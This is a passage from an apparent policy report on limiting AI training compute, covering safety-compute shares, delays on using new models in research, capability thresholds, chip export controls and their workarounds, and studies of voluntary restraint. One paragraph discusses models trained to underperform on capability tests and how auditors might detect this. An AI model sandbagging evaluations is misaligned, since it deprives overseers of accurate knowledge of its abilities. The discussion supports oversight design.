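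The proposal requires companies to publish the results and most of the code from research that uses the safety share. Evaluators therefore don't have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, which is often impossible because many projects do both. A company that used this compute for ordinary product research would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors.

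But a company that has to publish its code may keep its best methods out of the safety work, so the results may apply less well to its real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting the share at about 5%, letting researchers ask auditors for exceptions, and raising the share once the arrangement works. Without a trial, it's hard to know whether companies would do useful research this way or publish whatever met the quota.

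The AI Futures Project also names a more basic weakness, which is that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help with safety research. A fixed cap has a similar problem, since it restricts developers most when new and less as algorithms improve.

### Rules on which models may do AI research

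The AI Futures Project's other main proposal would let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would hardly slow progress while AI contributes little to research, but would slow it a lot once AI does most of the research. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore have little reason to object to it.

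On METR's trend, the length of the tasks AI can do grows about 5.7-fold in nine months. If the newest models could do 20-hour tasks, the models allowed in research could do tasks of about 3.5 hours. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the rule would slow the trend.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a milder version of the same idea. Diario TI reports that the wait would exempt safety work and that an agency could extend it. The progressive news outlet Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that these periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

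Both versions restrict internal use, which most compute rules don't cover. With a nine-month wait, customers would probably get each model long before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one, so outsiders would have time to find its faults first.

An auditor would have to decide when a model is helping with AI research. Designing a training method clearly counts, but repairing the company's general software may not, even though faster software also speeds up research. An exception for safety work would make this harder to decide, and the AI Futures Project would drop the exception if companies abused it.

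### Capability thresholds and perplexity

The most direct alternative to a compute cap is to regulate what a model can do, and Amodei now prefers this approach. According to Diario TI's account of his November essay, he would block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability unless their safety has improved to match. A qualified agency would set the levels, and the essay doesn't propose any.

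In June, he still saw a use for compute thresholds. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed independent tests for models above a threshold and would have let the government block a release depending on the results, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). The two positions are compatible because compute would be used only to select models for testing, and decisions to block them would be based on the test results. Heim and Koessler recommended something close to this.

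OpenAI has suggested a particular measure, **perplexity**, to use alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the text has *n* tokens and the model gave the *i*-th correct token a probability of *p_i*, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p_i* )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and has published its own record as a step toward a shared measure. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the requirements to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

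Perplexity improves with better algorithms as well as with more compute, so a perplexity limit would not loosen each year the way a fixed compute cap does. But two companies' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and the same unit, since companies divide text into tokens differently. The text also has to stay secret, or a developer could train on it. And perplexity mainly measures pretraining, so, like the simplest compute caps, it captures little of what a model gains from reinforcement learning or from calculating longer before it answers.

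Developers also can't measure a model's abilities as early as they can calculate its training compute, so a capability limit may stop a run partway through, or take effect only after the model exists and someone could steal it.

Developers might also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested skills, which should reveal hidden ability, and by having AI review the company's research for signs of cheating. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work at the same organization, are more pessimistic about judging models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model may pose later. Tests might then give companies "a stamp of approval" to carry on as before.

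The AI Futures Project would ideally regulate risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the law would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. That limit is extremely high, because if three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of a catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group gives 1% as an example of what might be achievable if the United States acted alone while AI was advancing very rapidly, and says even that could be hard to reach.

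Such a system could reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design, which no compute rule does. But it would depend heavily on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule on compute shares applies to every company equally, and a violation is easier to prove. A legislature that doesn't trust its future regulators may therefore have good reason to choose a compute rule, even if it accepts that compute is a poorer measure of danger.

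## How companies respond when a compute limit binds

No country has capped training compute, so nobody has seen how a frontier developer behaves under a cap. The closest case is the US export controls on AI chips, which since October 2022 have set numerical limits on the chips that companies may sell to China without a license. Chipmakers, data center operators and Chinese developers have had four years to respond.

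### The 2022 limits and the chips that Nvidia built under them

The October 2022 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license for any chip that met two thresholds at once. The chip had to score at least 4,800 for calculating speed, and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to reach a limit that the law firm Covington (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second.

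BIS now calls the score total processing performance. It is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, more than three times the limit. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them idle.

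A chip needed a license only if it passed both tests, so Nvidia had to change only one feature. It made the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. According to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, which was about when the rule came out. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 also with a 400-gigabyte-per-second connection. Moving the same data takes 50% longer at the lower speed, but chips spend only part of their time exchanging data, so training probably slowed by less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

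Nvidia's response was legal, and such responses are common when rules regulate something easy to measure in place of what the government cares about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example from arms control. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons "in orbit." The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, which didn't count as in orbit. It agreed to a better-worded ban only in 1979. The institute doesn't conclude that lawmakers should avoid such measures altogether. A speed limit is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it.

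### The 2023 revision, the H20 and the rules now

In October 2023 BIS announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* that it was dropping the interconnect test. From that November, a chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a license however slowly it communicated with other chips. This covered the A800 and H800, because Nvidia had slowed their connections but not their calculations.

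BIS also added a test of performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area. This was meant to stop companies from buying more small chips to do the work of a few large ones. Three chips that score 1,600 each can do as much calculation as one that scores 4,800. Export Compliance Daily reports that under the new test, a chip scoring as little as 1,600 could need a license if its performance density was high enough.

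Exporters of certain chips just below the limits had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license, so BIS was watching the range where it expected the next redesign. A compute cap could similarly require developers to report compute use just below it.

Nvidia announced the H20 the month the revised limits took effect. It has fewer processing cores than the H100 but keeps fast memory, which helps most when a trained model is answering users. BIS required a license for the H20 starting in spring 2025, then approved sales that summer on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Chinese government responded by raising security concerns about the H20, and soon effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

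The rules have loosened and tightened since then. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). From January 2026 BIS would consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Two months after Trump's decision, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

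*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. As of early December, lawmakers are trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

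### Smuggling, go-betweens and divided companies

US officials also suspect some companies of breaking the rules. The best known is Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues write that Commerce agents investigated it for months over suspected smuggling and that the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive controlled goods.

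The Congressional Research Service describes several other methods:

- Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used chip design firms as go-betweens so that TSMC would make its Ascend AI chips despite US restrictions.
- A Chinese memory chip maker reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell below the 2022 limits.
- In 2020, after BIS had listed Huawei, the company sold its Honor phone business to a group with government ties and reportedly moved some research teams there. BIS did not list Honor, which could then work with American suppliers again.

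Successful smugglers leave little evidence, so the number of chips they have moved is hard to estimate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could not trace roughly 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China in general and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary use, so the figures show only how many could be hidden.

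Violations can also take years to become public. In July 2025 the American company Cadence pleaded guilty over chip design software it had begun selling to a Chinese military university in 2015.

### Renting chips in other countries

For a Chinese developer, renting chips was simpler than smuggling them, and for several years it appeared to be legal. The 2023 revision of US export controls required a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. It didn't clearly state whether a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent time on them to a Chinese company. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

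According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the world's ten largest importers of AI chips, importing far more than their economies would suggest, and companies built data centers there to supply computing to China. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have restricted this, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Some Chinese companies may also have obtained chips directly through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, without the necessary licenses, according to Quartz (2026).

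The licensing rule of November 19, 2026, is aimed at this rental market. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will give Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 points of total processing performance. At 16,000 points for each H100, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and take about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore works much like a speed cap on rented computing, except that BIS can grant a license to exceed it. The limit is also low compared with the proposed international agreements, which would allow a peak speed at least 13 times as high.

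BIS seems to have learned from earlier workarounds. The rule adds up computing across data centers that share work, so companies can't get under the limit just by splitting work between sites. It also covers access through intermediaries and data centers that start serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a license too, with an exception for American companies.

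Operators still have some room to stay under the limit by splitting their computing across sites. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Several unconnected sites might each offer 700 H100s without reaching the limit. A developer could hardly use them for one large training run, but could use them to serve customers or run small experiments.

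BIS now says the 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier rentals contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's previous advice. Whoever is right, the rule's wording left enough doubt for a large rental business to grow for three years. A training cap would need to specify from the start whether it covers rented compute.

### What the limits have cost Chinese developers

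Chinese developers have said little in public about how compute limits affect them, so most of the figures come from unnamed people who know the companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, has the most detail. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents the computing it trains on and prefers overseas providers. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which might delay its next flagship until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot also reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center.

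Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. The new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

If these estimates are right, the rule would slow Moonshot much more than any frontier developer has voluntarily slowed itself. Six extra months is more than four times Anthropic's six-week delay. On METR's trend, the length of tasks the best models can complete grows about 3.2-fold in six months. However, Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cutoff. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, and that BIS will judge each request separately.

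Chip limits are only one cause of the delays. Anthropic and OpenAI have also become better at stopping other developers from distilling their models, and this had already delayed GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that those defenses mostly affect smaller updates in the near term, while limits on rented computing affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

Both companies are looking for substitutes. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has begun training on answers from Google's and Meta's models. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which reuses an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large.

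Domestic chips are the most important substitute in the long run. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Because the controls keep imports out, that share would rise even if Chinese production didn't grow, so it doesn't show that supply is adequate. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training. He expects to know in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Chan thinks the gap with American models will widen at first, but that the Chinese industry will become harder to restrict over time.

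After four years of chip limits, Chinese developers are still only months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate that models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind, and suggests that this could grow to nine months. The small gap is weak evidence about how well the limits worked, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them, and Chinese developers could rent restricted chips for most of that time.

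### How far this applies to a cap on domestic training

Of these responses, Nvidia's redesigns are probably the most likely to recur under a domestic cap. Nvidia, an American company, was responding lawfully to its own government's rule. A developer under a cap would have the same reason to look for whatever the law doesn't count, such as reinforcement learning or inference.

The government was also slow to close the gaps:

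| What the rule restricted | How companies stayed outside it | Time until the US closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with both high speed and fast connections | Nvidia slowed the connections (A800, H800) | 13 months |
| Chips with high speed or high density | Nvidia removed cores and kept fast memory (H20) | About 18 months, though BIS soon approved sales again |
| Sales to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries | Chinese companies rented chips abroad | 3 years |

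Companies can also act before a limit takes effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes time to write its rules, and that this delay may give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips and equipment. Similarly, a developer that expected a training cap could rush to start its largest run before the cap took effect. To discourage this, a legislature could apply the cap to runs already in progress.

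The smuggling record is a poorer guide to how American developers would respond to a limit. Chinese developers are largely beyond the reach of American law, so the US government has had to act mainly on their suppliers, whereas it could question an American developer's staff and inspect its records. Chinese developers also have help from their government, which opposes the controls. It has restricted exports of rare earth magnets and other materials in response, and it finances a domestic chip industry. When it approved an Nvidia acquisition in 2020, it required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics chips. An American developer would have no such help at home, although another country might offer to host its data centers.

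Export controls and caps on the size of training runs also create different incentives. Export controls limit a company's access to chips but not what it does with them, so every additional chip lets a Chinese developer train more. Under a cap, more chips would not make a larger run legal, so a developer that wanted to cheat would do better to hide what its existing chips were doing. Inspectors who looked only for smuggled hardware could miss this.

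Enforcing a limit may be harder at home in one respect. The Trump administration agreed to H200 sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and BIS reportedly held back new controls on China during tariff talks. A training cap would directly restrict several of the country's most valuable companies, giving them even more reason to lobby.

### A well-measured case: French firms with 49 employees

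The chip controls involve only a few products, so they can't show how often companies stay just below a limit. Economists have measured this behavior much better among firms in France, where the law imposes many duties once a firm reaches 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a health and safety committee.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it fell suddenly at the legal threshold of 50 employees. Fewer than half as many manufacturing firms had 50 employees as had 49. There were too many firms just below the threshold and too few for some distance above it, as you would expect if some firms were staying small to avoid the legal duties that begin at 50.

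The size of this distortion also shows how much the duties cost. A firm that stops at 49 gives up the profit it could have made by growing, so it must expect the duties to cost more than that. The economists built this choice into a model of firms that differ in productivity and estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labor would. They put the total loss at about 3.4% of GDP, or 0.9% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

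The headcounts came from firms' own tax filings, so some firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. A cluster below a compute threshold would be ambiguous in the same way, because developers could be training smaller models or underreporting their compute.

### Do AI developers stay below the thresholds?

No published study seems to have tested whether developers size their training runs to stay under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Such a study would be hard to do. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most well-known commercial developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The paper lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, it can't show whether a model is just above or just below a threshold.

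There are also far fewer frontier models than French firms. Suppose six models had training compute close to 10^25 FLOP and five of them were below it. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, at least five of the six would still be below the threshold about 11% of the time (7 ÷ 64). Most models are far below 10^26 FLOP because their developers had no use for so much compute or couldn't afford it, so avoidance would show up only as an unusual number of models just under the threshold.

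Frontier developers may have little reason to stay below today's compute thresholds, because crossing one mostly means more testing and reporting, while staying below it means giving up a more capable model. Smaller developers whose models would only slightly exceed a threshold are more likely to cluster just below it. Under a mandatory cap, this clustering would be normal, because every developer that wanted to train a larger model would stop just short of the limit. An inspector would then have to check whether the reported compute figures were true.

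There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI developer underreporting its training compute to a regulator. This is only weakly reassuring, because few regulators have had the records needed to check the reported figures.

Companies sometimes withhold models from particular markets, but the best-known case doesn't involve compute. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not offer its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. That same month it released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, even though the model was well above the EU's compute threshold. If the threshold had been Meta's main concern, it would have held back the 405B model first. Meta's decision still shows that a company will give up part of a market because of regulation, and a compute limit could have the same effect if it were costly enough.

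### Responses to expect, and how to notice them

Anyone enforcing a compute limit can watch for six responses:

| Response | Example from the chip controls | Sign to look for under a training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Nvidia's A800, just under the connection limit | Models keep improving quickly while the compute that counts stays flat |
| Splitting | Huawei's sale of Honor | Related companies or sites, each just below the limit, share staff, code or data |
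| Relocation | Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia | A country imports far more chips than its own companies could use |
| Substitution | Z.ai and DeepSeek adapted to Huawei chips | A developer changes suppliers, or sends huge numbers of queries to rivals' models |
| Concealment | Suspected smuggling through Megaspeed | Reported compute is too low for the chips a company owns and the electricity it uses |
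| Compliance | Moonshot reportedly gave up its Indonesian deal | Companies cancel contracts, apply for licenses and release models later |

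## How to predict whether a mandate displaces or reinforces voluntary restraint

A compute limit can displace voluntary restraint, leading a developer to do less about things the limit doesn't cover, such as safety testing or its own staff's use of a new model. It can also reinforce restraint, leading the developer to do more than the limit requires. Nobody has been able to measure either effect for a cap on training, but researchers have studied similar questions in day-care centers, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. These settings differ a lot from an AI company, so each study is better used as evidence that a mechanism exists than as a forecast.

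### A fine that parents treated as a price

The best-known study of displacement, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), tracked late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centers closed at 4 p.m., but their contracts didn't specify what would happen if a parent came late. A teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child still there ten minutes after closing. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centers dropped the fine.

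| Late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where parents had to pay for it, and it stayed high after they no longer had to.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and their data can't show which is right. The first is that parents had been reluctant to take advantage of a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The second is that parents learned how lenient the centers were. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared the center would expel the child. When the center responded with a small fine, parents concluded that this was the worst it would do.

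The second explanation applies more easily to AI, since it doesn't require a company to feel guilty. A developer that faces no specific law may hold back partly because it can't predict how a government would react to a disaster. If a law then sets a modest fine for exceeding a compute limit, the developer may decide that the fine is all it has to fear, and repealing the law might not restore its caution.

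In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated their experiment, this time tracking individual families, and again found that the fine increased lateness. The increase was largest among families that had been late most often before the fine. If companies behaved the same way, a weak penalty would have the worst effect on the least careful developers.

But the fine was small, less than a babysitter's hourly wage and below the 75-shekel fine for parking. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. A French city that fined late parents got the opposite result from theirs. It explained to parents how their lateness affected the staff, set the fine according to the length of the delay and the family's income, and could exclude a child as a last resort. The danger therefore seems to come far more from weak penalties that look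 like the final consequence than from penalties in general.

### A cap that cautious developers treat as a target

A cap can also weaken voluntary restraint even if every developer complies with it. Suppose three developers would train with 1, 4 and 10 units of compute without a law, and a government caps each at 5.

| | No law | Cap of 5; cautious developers stay put | Cap of 5; everyone moves to the cap |
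|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second developer | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Third developer | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 15 |

The third developer has to cut its compute by 5 units. If the other two don't react, the total falls from 15 to 10. If they both move up to the cap, they add 4 units and 1 unit, which cancels the reduction.

If every developer uses as much compute as a cap allows, the total is the cap multiplied by the number of developers. A cap therefore guarantees a lower total only if it is below the average that developers would have chosen without it. Suppose three developers would have used an average of 5 units each, or 15 in total. A cap of 4 would limit them to 12, but a cap of 6 would let them use 18, which is more than they would have used with no law.

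Total compute isn't always the right measure of risk. If the danger comes mainly from the single most capable model, the cap helps in both cases, because the largest run shrinks from 10 units to 5. But if every developer with a fairly capable model adds its own chance of an accident, three developers at 5 units could be worse than one at 10.

The cautious developers might move up for several reasons. Their investors could ask why they are using less than the law allows. Managers could take the cap as an official judgment that 5 units are safe, and expect compliance to help them in court if something goes wrong. But a developer that uses 1 unit because it can't afford more won't move. Only restraint that a company chose can be displaced, so to apply this example you need to know why each developer is below the limit.

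The closest evidence comes from credit cards, whose interest rates many American states capped. In *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, Knittel and Stango (2003) found that in the early 1980s issuers often charged the legal maximum even where competition should have kept rates lower. The ceiling gave them a rate to settle on without talking to each other. Such coordination became harder by the end of the decade, as issuers began to compete nationally.

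Card issuers and AI developers have different incentives, however. An issuer that charges the legal maximum gains when its competitors do too, because customers can't switch to a cheaper card, whereas a developer that trains up to the cap gains nothing when its rivals do the same. The credit card study shows that firms sometimes move toward a legal limit they could have ignored, but we can't infer from it how often developers would.

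### Restraint under the threat of a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between companies and consumers. Consumers have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so if companies clean up enough by themselves, consumers no longer find the effort worthwhile. The paper also reports larger reductions in toxic releases from American factories where more people belonged to conservation groups. It uses membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, but this is an indirect measure, since the same people may also put pressure on companies as customers or neighbors.

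A company that restrains itself to prevent a law loses that reason once the law passes, and may drop the restraint. If the law requires less than the company was already doing, the result is displacement. The company may also relax if a bill clearly fails, but that isn't displacement, because no rule took effect.

The same threat can also increase restraint, and economists have worked out roughly how much. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. Its expected cost is then

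0.3 × $100 million = $30 million

so the company gains from any voluntary agreement that costs less than $30 million and reliably keeps the law away. If the chance of a law rises to 60%, the company would accept an agreement costing up to $60 million. This is a simplified version of the reasoning in a model by Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. They found that a more likely law generally leads to a stronger agreement, and that if the law is likely enough, the agreement can be as strong as would be best for society.

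An agreement may still protect the public less than the law would have. A regulator who thinks a law has only a 30% chance of passing may settle for very little, since the alternative is probably nothing. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson 1998) summarizes the published version of the model, in which the outcome also depends on who has more bargaining power and how costly it is for the government to pay subsidies. Segerson adds that a regulator must be prepared to carry out the threat, or nobody will believe it.

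When several companies could avoid a law through voluntary restraint, each would prefer that the others restrain themselves, since all of them benefit if the law isn't passed. Segerson and Miceli found that this can prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies still have a reason to join even though others benefit without joining. The AI industry looked somewhat like this in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and their main competitors announced nothing comparable.

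These models cover laws that have not yet passed, so they don't directly show reinforcement, which requires a rule in force. But a first law can produce the same effect if it makes a stricter one more likely. For example, a legislature could require companies to report on their training and let an agency impose a cap if the reports were alarming. Developers would then still have a reason to restrain themselves, because doing so could help them avoid the cap. If legislators instead present a law as final, and especially if it also stops the states from passing their own, developers have less reason to do more than it requires.

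### Assurance that rivals are bound too

A small example shows how a law can change the prisoner's dilemma that discourages developers from slowing down alone. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

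A gets 1 more by racing than by restraining itself, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

Now suppose a law makes racing illegal, with a fine *F* and a probability *q* that inspectors catch a developer who races. Racing stops paying once the expected penalty is greater than the gain:

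*q* × *F* > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than twice what a company gains from a violation. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than ten times the gain. For example, if releasing a model early were worth an extra $2 billion to a company, and it had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. As inspection gets worse, the necessary fine soon becomes one that a court might refuse to impose or a company couldn't pay.

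If the fine is large enough, both developers restrain themselves, so neither pays it and each gets 3 instead of 1. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule against something it is still doing. Some of the people who signed the July 2026 letter run AI companies, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said of the signers, "They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. But in this example, a company that stopped alone would go from 1 to 0.

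But the law has to bind both developers. If it covers only A and the penalty is high enough, A restrains itself, B races, and A ends up with 0. This is the US government's main objection to a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause," because China wouldn't.

So far the two developers are only complying. To get reinforcement, they must also prefer restraint when they expect it from each other. Suppose a developer that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it would suffer from an accident too. A now does better to restrain itself if B does (3 instead of 2), but still does better to race if B races (1 instead of 0). If A thinks that B will restrain itself with probability *p*, A should do the same when

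3*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*)

which means *p* > 1/2. In this version no fine is needed. Each developer only has to believe that the other will probably hold back, and a rule that lets inspectors confirm this could be enough. Developers who trusted each other on the subject of the rule might then also hold back in ways that it doesn't require.

It isn't clear which version describes frontier developers. Anthropic's policy fits the second one fairly well, since the company promises to delay in some cases if all competitors with similar models can make strong safety arguments. OpenAI has complained of having to pause without knowing what standards its rivals followed, which suggests that it would restrain itself more if it knew. But The Next Web reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values." A company that thinks this way may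 race even if it is sure that the others won't.

Developers also make this choice repeatedly, which can support restraint without a law. With the payoffs in the first table, suppose each developer restrains itself until the other races, and then races forever. A developer that races first gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If it values each round *d* times as much as the one before, the later losses total 2*d* / (1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain when *d* is at least 1/3. Even fairly impatient developers could therefore keep up their restraint.

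Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development doesn't meet the conditions under which repeated interaction sustains voluntary restraint. The companies would have to be patient, expect no final round, and see exactly what the others are doing. A developer has little reason to care about later rounds if it expects whichever company first automates AI research to win permanently. Dasdan also wrote that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize," but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused the following year. Those pauses were short and mostly followed security failures, so they are weak evidence against the argument as a whole. A law could help meet at least the third condition by giving inspectors access to training records.

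### Why self-regulation worked better for reactors than for chemicals

A voluntary program is worth protecting from displacement only if it changes what companies do. In October 1989, the main American chemical trade association created one called Responsible Care, after a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. But the codes didn't set pollution limits, and companies assessed their own progress. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

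King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether the program worked. It used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products.

Companies that polluted more than comparable ones were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than other companies after joining, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection, since membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones.

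The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, and the program may have contributed by drawing attention to companies outside it.

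After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant staff to inspect its members' reactors. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO's success, takes its title from the operators' belief that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Once a year, INPO ranks the plants from best to worst in a closed meeting of the companies' leaders, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

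The chemical association also relied on embarrassing its weaker members in front of their peers, so peer pressure can't be the whole explanation. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's work, point to three differences. INPO had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." INPO twice gave its private assessment of a plant to the commission, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

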